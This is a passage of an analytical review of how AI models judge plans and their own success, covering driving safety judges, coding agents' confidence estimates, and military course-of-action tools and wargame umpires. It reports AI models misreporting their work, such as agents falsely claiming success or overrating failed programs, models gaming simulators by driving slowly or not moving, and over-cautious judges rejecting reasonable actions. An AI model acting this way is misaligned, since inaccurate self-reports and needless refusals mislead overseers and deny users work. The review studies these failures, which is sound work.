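Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They drew a car's planned path on the image from its front camera and asked two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, whether the path was safe. The car then followed each path for 2.5 seconds in the CARLA simulator, without replanning. A path counted as unsafe if the car hit anything, which happened for 2,489 of the 15,321 test images.

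| Model | Colliding paths called unsafe | Safe paths called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 39.1% | 1.9% |

Qwen approved more than 95% of the paths that ended in a collision. About 84% of its verdicts were correct, roughly the same accuracy as calling every path safe.

These verdicts miss many dangerous paths, but that alone doesn't prove overconfidence. A model that puts the chance of a collision at 30% will still answer "safe" if it has to choose one word. The probabilities behind the answers are a better test, and the paper's results for a stricter alarm rule allow a rough check. Among the paths to which Qwen gave a more than 90% chance of being safe, about 14% ended in a collision, compared with the fewer than 10% expected from a calibrated judge. For Cosmos the share was about 6%. Qwen was therefore somewhat overconfident at this level, while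 Cosmos was not, even though it missed most collisions.

The models also had little information. A still image shows where a pedestrian is but not how fast they are walking, and one of the three kinds of scenario involved hard braking. Both models are small, and many of the images are neighbouring frames from the same videos, so the evidence is weaker than 15,321 cases would suggest. By calibrating against simulated outcomes, Marques and colleagues could raise the share of colliding paths flagged to almost 90%, but this also flagged about half of the safe paths.

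An "accident rate" in a driving paper may come from a language model's judgement rather than a simulator. In *GUARDAD*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave driving models accident-prone scenes and had GPT-4o and Qwen-3 judge whether each response would have led to an accident. For one driving model, the accident rate was 64% according to GPT-4o and 81% according to Qwen-3. Each judge's figure varied by less than a percentage point over ten repetitions, so repeating the test with only one judge would not have revealed the disagreement. The researchers also ran a separate test in the CARLA simulator.

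### Following a recording or letting traffic respond

Simulated collisions also depend on how the other vehicles are controlled. In open-loop evaluation, researchers compare a plan with a recording of a real drive, so the other vehicles move the same way whatever the plan is. In closed-loop evaluation, the simulator carries out the plan and computes what happens next, usually with other vehicles that react. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines the two, since the car's movements change what its cameras see but the other vehicles still follow a recording.

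Replaying recorded traffic can make a plan look more dangerous than it is. In the first lane change above, a replayed car behind would never brake and would hit the car in front after six seconds. A replay can also hide a danger. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that cuts in narrowly. In a replay the other car holds its course and nothing happens, but a simulated driver who reacts may brake suddenly or swerve into someone else.

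The oldest open-loop measure is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Wang and colleagues compared this distance with the closed-loop driving score, using published results for seven driving systems, most of them trained specially for driving rather than general-purpose language models. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The system that stayed closest to the human path, at 0.73 metres, had the second-lowest driving score, while the system with the highest score was 0.92 metres away. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs in its table give −0.14. Either correlation is too weak for the distance to be much use in predicting how well a system drove. One reason, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that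 open-loop measures often penalise a valid alternative, such as waiting safely where the human overtook.

A newer open-loop score, from the benchmark NAVSIM, checks for collisions, leaving the road, short times to collision and slow progress. Its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90 across eight systems. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, since the closed-loop test penalises slow driving. That explanation doesn't fit their data very well, because they used a version of the test that scores slow driving separately, and two systems with lower progress scores than SafeDrive got higher driving scores. The cause is hard to identify from eight systems with run-to-run differences of about five points.

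*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compared how well 15 vision-language models answered questions about recorded scenes with their closed-loop driving in 100 simulated scenarios. The rank correlation with driving was 0.66 for questions about what is visible, 0.60 for questions that combine several views or moments, and 0.42 for questions that require reasoning about what happens next. With only 15 models, the 0.42 could be due to chance. ReasonDrive, a model trained for driving, was the best at predicting what other road users would do, with 78.9% correct against 62.6% for the next best, but its driving score was only 4.2. Gemma 3 27B got 57.0% of those predictions right and had the highest driving score, which was still only 12.6, apparently out of 100. Seven models had driving scores below 1. Predicting traffic is probably still useful, because training another model on those questions raised its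 driving score from 0.9 to 4.6, though training it to judge distances and locate objects helped slightly more.

Closed-loop tests can also show how a car trades progress against safety. In simulated roadworks, *WorkIng* (2026) found that two planners had nearly equal driving scores, although one drove more aggressively and the other committed fewer violations. An open-loop test can't show this difference because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

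The strongest current models can do some closed-loop driving without special training. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four of them control a real Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course marked with cones. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first corner. The car could keep moving while a model was thinking (2.4 metres in one development run), so a plan might be out of date before the car began to follow it. Between attempts, Grok and Sol wrote accurate diagnoses of their mistakes and then drove much as before, so a correct account of a failure doesn't guarantee better driving. The ranking is tentative because each model had only one session of up to three attempts.

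### Too much caution and too little

A judge can also be wrong by rejecting good manoeuvres. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) separates actions that are merely safe from those a reasonable driver would choose. Stopping on a clear motorway, for example, would avoid hitting the car ahead, but few people would consider it reasonable. The paper counts a model as over-cautious when it calls a reasonable action unsafe.

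In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two small language models drive in a highway simulator. At each step, a model read its speed and the time to collision in three lanes, then chose to speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. The researchers told the models to treat a time to collision under two seconds as dangerous and one over three seconds as clearly safe, and to aim for 30 m/s when conditions allowed. For comparison, the researchers also trained a conventional program by trial and error in the simulator. Each driver had 100 runs on each road. The speeds below are converted from the paper's speed scores.

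| Road | Driver | Runs without a collision | Lane changes per run | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast highway | Gemma3-12B | 94% | 0 | 20.5 m/s |
| Fast highway | Qwen3-14B | 72% | 0.03 | 22.6 m/s |
| Fast highway | Trained program | 79% | 3.61 | 26.4 m/s |
| Merging traffic | Gemma3-12B | 75% | 0 | 21.4 m/s |
| Merging traffic | Qwen3-14B | 31% | 0.01 | 25.6 m/s |
| Merging traffic | Trained program | 73% | 1.07 | 27.4 m/s |

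Gemma appeared to be the safest driver on the fast highway because it drove close to 20 m/s, the lowest speed on the scale, and never changed lanes. Anvar and colleagues point out that slow driving exploits a limitation of the simulator, because it reduces encounters with other vehicles. Qwen also avoided lane changes, but it crashed in 69 of 100 merging runs. In one example, the time to collision was one second in the current lane and four seconds in the right lane. The instructions favoured moving right, but both models slowed down instead. Neither model sped up when the road ahead was clear for six seconds.

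The same two failures appear when models help to train other driving programs. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested methods in which a language model writes the reward, the formula that scores a driving program during training. Two of them had collision rates of 77% and 93%, but the average collision speeds were only about 0.5 km/h, so these rates exaggerate the harm. A method that took its reward from a vision-language model had a collision rate of 6%, mostly because the car had learned to avoid moving.

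In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five small vision-language models on accident videos, with and without written reasoning about how the accident could have been avoided. Training with the reasoning generally made the models better at choosing to stop when they should, but worse at keeping their speed when that was right. The clearest case is VideoLLaMA2-7B, which had to classify videos by whether they contained an accident.

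| VideoLLaMA2-7B | Accidents recognised | Accident-free videos recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reasoning | 47.9% | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| With the reasoning | 72.3% | 28.7% | 50.5% |

Random guessing would average 50%. The training made the model much more likely to report an accident but no better at telling which videos had one. In Gao and colleagues' test, by contrast, fuller instructions raised the false-alarm rate by 20 points but the share of collisions detected by 42 points, so Gemini got better at distinguishing collisions from non-collisions. When Oh and Lee also hid parts of the accident scenes, their models changed their decisions about as often when the hidden object was unrelated to the accident as when it had caused it.

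## Software agents that state their chance of success

Few of the models in the driving, household and combat tests gave a probability, so most of those tests could show misjudgement but not overconfidence. Overconfidence is easier to measure in coding agents, because they can state the chance that a repair to a program will work, and hidden tests then show whether it does.

These experiments involve no physical movement, so only some of their findings apply to drones or robots. The closest match to judging a physical plan is the review of a finished repair, or patch, by a model that may read code but not run it. Like the pharmacy's ten legs, the patch is fixed in advance and the reviewer has to work out what it would do. The tendency to approve whatever looks sensible could well carry over to physical plans, but the size of the gap probably doesn't, because it depends on how hard the tasks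 are. These experiments also have no equivalent of trajectory-level risk, since the same patch normally passes or fails the same tests every time, and a failed test doesn't show how much harm the fault would do. The code also contains most of what decides the outcome, whereas a written robot plan doesn't include how often the gripper slips.

An estimate made before the agent starts work is less like judging a plan, because the agent has no patch to read and is forecasting its own ability.

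### Before, during and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Three models attempted the tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success, either from the task and existing code alone or with the finished patch as well. In a third version, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

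| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before the work | After, ordinary review | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The paper's abstract highlights Gemini, which estimated its chance of success at 77% but had a success rate of 22%. Its estimates were even further off before it began work, when it gave nearly every task a 99% chance.

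Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and all nine sets of estimates scored worse. The best score was 0.26, for Claude when it looked for bugs, and the worst was 0.77, for Gemini when it estimated before starting the work. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

Asking several models didn't help much. Before the work began, all three models' estimates of success were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

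The researchers also had the models read the record of each repair when it was a quarter, half and three quarters complete. Average estimates fell steadily, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Confidence fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed, so the decline may not reflect growing realism. Claude's fell by 46 points in those runs, compared with 38 in the failures. Claude was underconfident by 10 points at the three-quarter mark, but its average for finished patches was back at 61%. An average close to the success rate at one stage is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

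*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which confidence moved the other way. The researchers gave ten models 499 tasks from an easier collection, SWE-bench Verified, and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. These agents were judging work they were still doing, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record and asked it to consider signs of confusion. The models and tasks differed too, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

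### Whether seeing the patch helps

Kaddour and colleagues found that models tended to be slightly better at separating successes from failures when they had seen only the task than when they had also seen the patch, although seeing the patch should help. The AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's two intervals also overlap heavily. The researchers consider it suggestive that the earlier estimate did better for all three models. But if the timing made no difference, this would happen one time in eight with three independent models, and these three were not fully independent because they were tested on the same 100 tasks.

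The larger experiment by Barkan and colleagues doesn't support a general advantage for early estimates. Four of their ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step. The Sonnet models improved at first and then got worse, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. Seeing the solution seems to help some models, though less than one would expect.

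Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the model gave it a 45% chance of success and noted that it might not know the underlying software's exact name for the setting. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. A well-written flight plan could have the same effect, although one example doesn't show how common the effect is.

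### Looking for bugs

Telling reviewers to look for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models, as measured by expected calibration error, which groups estimates of similar size and averages the gap between the stated and actual success rates. This error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

According to Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary reviewers mostly looked for evidence that a patch was right and seldom tried to show that it was wrong. One patch that failed was meant to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

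However, the instruction can improve calibration without helping the reviewer find faults. When most patches fail, a reviewer who takes ten points off every estimate will be better calibrated. This seems to have happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones. A standard statistical correction of its ordinary estimates did far better, with a calibration error of 0.01. But GPT's ordinary reviews barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the corrected estimates would probably be close to 35% for most patches.

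The instruction may have helped the other two models distinguish bad patches from good ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but neither difference is statistically significant. The extra scrutiny also raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

Using a different model as the reviewer didn't remove the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches did succeed more often in the full set of tasks, so GPT's ratings of its own patches aren't clear evidence of favouritism.

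### Nine contracts and a record of failures

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to state their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before trying it. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that a model could not solve the problem in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

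The next experiment put money on the forecasts. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for a Python problem, and could accept or decline. A correct solution earned a dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar. Earlier offers and results stayed in the prompt. Half the problems came from a set that every model had solved and half from a set that every model had failed, so the expected profit per offer was

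profit = ½ × ( share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted )

Accepting every job earns nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones earns 50 cents per offer. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable jobs and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 15 cents per offer. It can therefore make money by declining the jobs to which it gives the lowest chance of success, even if it never gets better at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones.

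Claude Sonnet 3.5 did roughly this. Its AUROC didn't improve, but by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices and made almost no profit. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make money, while Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, the actual share of solvable jobs.

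Sonnet's average estimate fell only a little while its acceptances fell a lot. Barkan and colleagues explain this by showing that each model accepted a job fairly consistently when its estimate was above some threshold. With equal stakes, anyone who cares only about average profit should accept at anything over 50%. The models had higher thresholds, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. At the threshold p, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

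p × (value of gaining a dollar) = (1 − p) × (value of losing a dollar)

A threshold of 80% means that losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. Suppose a model with this threshold estimates its chance of success at between 80% and 90% for most jobs. If a few failures lower all its estimates by ten points, it will decline nearly all of those jobs, even though it still gives itself at least a 70% chance of success at each.

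Risk aversion may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers told the models to decline any job they weren't confident about. They also told the models that past failures were a sign of overconfidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models would have learned from the results alone. When people use these estimates, the threshold for acting matters as much as the estimate itself. A drone operator who flies every route with a stated chance of success above 50% would take risks that the same model might have declined.

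A model's track record can also help another model predict its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models predict the rates of their own behaviour, rather than their success at tasks. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04 when models had only an abstract description of the behaviour and 0.19 when they also saw their own measured history. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted other models' rates from the same histories, so the models had no special advantage in reading their own.

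### Believed feasibility and feasibility given the facts

Some plans fail even though every step goes as intended. For example, the pharmacy's drone could fly all ten legs perfectly but arrive at the old address of a clinic that moved last week. The judge could not predict this from an old map, and better flying would not help.

*When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities. J(π | I) is the believed feasibility of plan π, given the information I that the planner has, and E(π | φ) is its objective feasibility, given all the facts of the situation, φ. The paper calls a mismatch between the two epistemic miscalibration. It is hard to detect because every tool works and no error message appears. In the paper's example, an agent follows a plan to search the web and gets valid replies, but they never contain the evidence that the task needs.

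A single mismatch isn't necessarily overconfidence in the sense used so far. If nine clinics in ten are still at their old address, 90% is a sensible estimate from the old map, even for the clinic that moved. The planner is overconfident only if plans it rates at 90% fail more than one time in ten. Lowering its estimates would correct overconfidence, but avoiding a failure caused by an outdated address requires a newer map.

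Wang and colleagues built a system of three agents that plan, act and check the results, each with a different memory of the task. In every round, the planner proposes nine next steps. Each agent rates the feasibility of each proposal from 1 to 5 and predicts the ratings the other two will give. The system is supposed to choose the proposal whose ratings are stable across the agents. When this choice differs from the planner's favourite, the system adds a warning to the planner's memory for later rounds.

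On six sets of questions, many of which required searching for information, average accuracy was 36.5% without repair and 46.3% with it. A simpler method that returned to an earlier step and planned again reached 41.6%. The experiment doesn't show that the planner's beliefs became better calibrated, because it measured correct answers and never compared the feasibility marks with how often the plans worked. Plans also earn higher marks for precise wording and complete reasoning, and the marks, like those for attack plans, aren't tied to success rates.

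The selection formula doesn't quite match its description either. It averages, over the agents,

log( own mark ) − log( average mark predicted for the others )

and picks the proposal with the highest result. A proposal that everyone marks 5 and expects the others to mark 5 gets 0. One that everyone marks 3 and expects the others to mark 2 gets about 0.41, so it wins despite lower marks and less agreement between own and predicted marks. This may be why selection alone didn't help. On the four question sets used to test the parts separately, average accuracy was 36.9% with neither part, 35.7% with selection only, and 46.5% when the warnings were added.

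*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes a more direct test. The model receives a mix of feasible and blocked tasks and states the probability that completion is warranted. Its answers are scored with AUROC, the Brier score and calibration error.

### Results from the second half of 2026

Not all newer models are overconfident. In preliminary tests in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then rated their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave ratings about 20 points above the percentage of hidden tests their programs passed. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, giving scores in the mid-90s to several programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5, released in July, usually underrated its work by more than 10 points.

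Opus 5 could hardly overestimate its average score, because its programs passed 96.8% of the tests on average. On one of the hardest programs, both Opus 5 and Sol guessed about 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. The newer models were also asked only "How well did you do?", so a mark of 86 may not have meant 86% of the tests. Opus 5's modest ratings of its programs don't seem to extend to physical work, since in the study by Lyu and colleagues it claimed success in almost half of the failed robot attempts on which it gave a verdict.

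*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked agents to state their confidence in answers they had researched. Sol was at least 90% confident in 123 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same kind of question and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

Reviewing code remains difficult even for recent models. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. The verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. The models gave no probabilities with their verdicts, so the results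 show poor discrimination more clearly than overconfidence. The test was also hard, because an agent had already submitted every wrong piece as finished.

Each wrong piece had a correct counterpart that the same agent had written for the same request, so reviewers couldn't do well just by recognising difficult requests. Predicting which tasks an agent will fail is a different ability from predicting which of its attempts at one task will fail. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found that a small model trained on the outcomes of its own runs could recognise from the first step which household tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Someone choosing between five routes to the same clinic needs the second ability. A high AUROC over a mixture of tasks, such as the 0.79 and 0.91 that *Proxy Confidence* (2026)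 reports for two agents using everyday apps, may come largely from recognising which tasks are hard.

Agents report their results far more accurately when a program can check the work. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents translated advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Of 2,969 reports that a task was solved or unsolved, 2,959 were correct, and the other ten were false claims of success. The agents could probably run the checker before reporting, which would have left them little to judge.

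Most software requests come without such a checker, and an unnoticed mistake then affects later work. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 20 requests in a row on the same program. A request that followed an unrepaired failure was about twice as likely to fail as one that started from working code. When the agent learned from an outside message only that its last piece of work had failed, and had one chance to fix that work, the share of programs that passed every test at the end rose from 51% to 59%. The two models that received the message for up to eight rounds still left more than 40% of their mistakes unfixed. Naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

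## Military planning tools: who decides whether a plan would work

Military staffs draw up several possible plans, called courses of action, and must decide which ones would work. Before an air strike is flown, nobody can test it the way hidden tests show whether a software repair works.

In early Kriegsspiel, a war game from the 1820s, tables and dice settled each clash, such as cannon fire against a line of infantry. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement instead, because the rules were too slow for real operations. According to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), the two methods have coexisted ever since. Developers of AI planning tools can have plans judged by human evaluators, a language model acting as umpire, or a physics-based simulator.

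### Ten options in eight seconds

The US Air Force has used human staff as the benchmark in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams get about two weeks to build AI tools, and military personnel test them in a simulated mission. In DASH-2, held in July 2025, the tools had to find the best available weapon for each target. This can involve combining weapons on two aircraft with a third aircraft for intelligence and a data link.

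Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the AI tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, said that some of the AI options weren't viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Each line of such a plan can look fine, because the sensor exists and the aircraft can carry it, and the fault appears only when somebody checks the sensor against the forecast.

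The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools were about as accurate as humans. It adds that a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one fault caused at least two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. Even a long list of options from such a tool may therefore contain no valid one. If each of ten options independently had a 30% chance of being invalid, all ten would almost never be invalid together, but options from the same faulty algorithm may well share the fault.

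Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost 17 hours to read 6,000 solutions, so in practice the user has to rely on the tool's own ranking. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes ranked lists, often with reasons attached, which gave the operators more confidence in their decisions. An operator would most need to know whether the top-ranked options were viable more often than the rest, but none of these reports covers this.

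### 97% for the best tool and 48% for people

In DASH-3, held in autumn 2025, people and AI systems produced whole courses of action for problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. The Air Force published the initial results in January 2026. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce their options, and that 48% of these counted as viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best tool. The AI systems could generate options in under a minute.

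The comparison favours the machines. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools, so the 97% is the best result out of perhaps seven, while the 48% covers the human staff as a group. As with the pharmacy's routes, picking the best of several results tends to overstate how good the winner is. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of options behind either percentage.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, added more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under a lot of pressure and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan with ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One had only two years' training. The participants worked with unclassified approximations of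 the networks and data they knew.

People and tools received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets. According to Ohlund, people often forgot or misremembered the details under pressure. The company behind the tool that scored 97% had put all the data, including the written guidance, into a consistent format beforehand. The score therefore reflects human preparation as well as the software's planning ability, and a tool given the raw documents might have done much worse.

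The spreadsheets included the chance that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. The judges of robot plans had no such figure for the chance that the grip would slip. A tool with these probabilities can calculate part of the risk instead of guessing it from the wording of a plan, although the result is only as accurate as the probabilities.

DASH-3 only partly included weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH-2. The simulation couldn't fully represent it, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. Ohlund says weather wasn't a primary focus, whereas SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes weather data as a key focus. Whichever account is right, the 97% figure is weak evidence that the tools had stopped choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

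### What a viable plan is worth

The Air Force evaluated the options, but the published accounts don't say who judged them, what made a plan viable, or whether anyone ran the plans in a simulator. The percentages are best read as expert opinion about plans on paper. They aren't success rates, because an expert might reasonably call a plan viable if it had a 60% chance of success. A list that is 97% viable could still contain many plans that would fail.

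The results also don't show how well language models judge plans. The reports describe AI tools, algorithms and microservices (small programs that each do one job), but don't state that every tool was a language model. Ohlund's remarks about the risk of invented facts in language models suggest that some were. Nobody reported asking the tools how many of their own options would pass, so DASH-3 can't show whether they were overconfident. The same goes for the human staff. The evaluators rejected 52% of the staff's options. The staff presumably thought most of them would work, but a planner with only minutes to work may submit an option without much faith in it.

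None of the tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the AI output "about 80% solutions". Nguyen was praising the output as a useful starting point, not estimating its chance of success.

In the May 2026 experiments, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports, one tool identified what was on the battlefield, a second matched it with weapons or other capabilities, and a third wrote courses of action. Different companies built the three tools in each simulation. One officer said a team that used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund said the data analysis was continuing, but early trends also showed much faster decisions.

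Speed is weak evidence that the final plan works. Errors can build up over the three tools as they can over the drone's ten legs. An error in the first tool may be hard to see in the output of the third, which could be a well-made plan for striking the wrong target. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured the decision process in real time during a later experiment in July, but it gives no viability rates to compare with the 97%.

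### Credible advice that did not help

A British study shows that AI advice can be judged favourably without improving results. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) connected language models to a simulator made by CAE, a defence training company. Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, took part. Ten CAE employees with no military experience had to protect an industrial site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle.

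One model wrote a complete plan at the start, a second turned that plan into a next step whenever something changed, and a third answered questions. Each participant went through four ten-minute scenarios, two with the assistant and two without. The easy scenarios had five threats that came one after another, and the hard ones had 14, some of which came at the same time.

| | Easy, no assistant | Easy, with assistant | Hard, no assistant | Hard, with assistant |
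|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |

The assistant improved neither measure. The only statistically significant difference was in the hard scenario, where people investigated about nine threats with the assistant and about twelve without it. The assistant may have drawn their attention away from the simulation. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's window and watched the simulation about a quarter less.

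The researchers also read the logs and found most of the advice credible. They didn't measure its accuracy objectively, and some of it was plainly wrong. The assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water, and told one user that more armed units were available when there was only one. It also proposed sending the nearest guard, although the site had only one guard and the assistant had no data on where any unit was.

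But the results don't prove that the advice was bad. Participants could ignore it, they asked few questions, and the task may have been too simple for advice to help. The simulator also measured how well people did with the assistant, not how well the assistant's own plans would have worked. A useful further test would have been to run the assistant's recommendations directly in the simulator, since the two were already connected, and count the threats resolved. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might invent fewer details, but they would still need the units' positions.

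### A language model as umpire

An umpire's ruling on a plan determines what happens in the game. Epstein tested how much a language-model umpire's freedom affects the result. The test used a discussion-based exercise, not a combat simulation, about the aftermath of an AI security incident, with roles such as investigators and regulators. The players' moves came from a fixed script. For each of 378 actions, a player gave the odds of success and arguments for and against. The umpire set a difficulty and a bonus or penalty, and the action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die, adjusted by the bonus or penalty, reached the difficulty.

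In the rulebook version, the difficulty comes straight from the player's stated odds:

difficulty = round( (100 − stated per cent) / 5 ) + 1

An action with stated odds of 60% has a difficulty of 9. In Epstein's example, the rules also gave a bonus of 2, so any roll of 7 or more would succeed, a 70% chance. The roll was 10, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same action freely, it set the difficulty at 12 with no bonus, a 45% chance, and the same roll of 10 failed.

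War-gaming handbooks call the rulebook method rigid adjudication. In semi-rigid adjudication, the model starts from the rulebook's number and may adjust it within limits. In free adjudication, it sets the number from its own judgement of the action. Epstein reran the umpires with the same die rolls, and the table shows the share of outcomes that changed.

| Change | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
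| Opus 5 judges the same actions again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the same actions again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Under free judgement, rerunning the same model changed almost as many outcomes as switching to another company's model. Switching raised the share of changed outcomes by about three percentage points over what the models' own inconsistency would produce, and this difference is uncertain because there were only nine games.

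These percentages show roughly how much the models' probabilities moved. With a fixed roll, an outcome changes only if the roll falls between the two rulings' thresholds, and the chance of that equals the difference between the two probabilities of success. Since 14 to 16% of outcomes changed, a free umpire's estimate seems to have moved by about 15 percentage points, on average, between one reading and the next. A planner who asks for a single estimate wouldn't see this variation.

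A panel of four models, whose median estimate set the odds, disagreed with the rulebook on 40 of the 378 outcomes. The overall success rate wouldn't reveal this either, because the panel turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, which raised the total number of successes only from 271 to 279. Disagreement among the members didn't help identify these rulings, since the panel differed from the rulebook about as often when its members agreed closely as when they were far apart. Members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

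If a conclusion depends on very few rulings, running the umpire again can change it. One of the exercise's published findings, that a new generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings across the nine games. The number of games with this result changed in every repeat run, rising in one and falling in three. An attack plan may likewise depend on a single step, such as whether the first strike disables a radar.

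### Consistent odds can still be wrong

Epstein says that none of this measures correctness. The exercise has no right answers, and no human umpires judged the same actions for comparison. The study also covers only one scenario, run on software from Epstein's own project.

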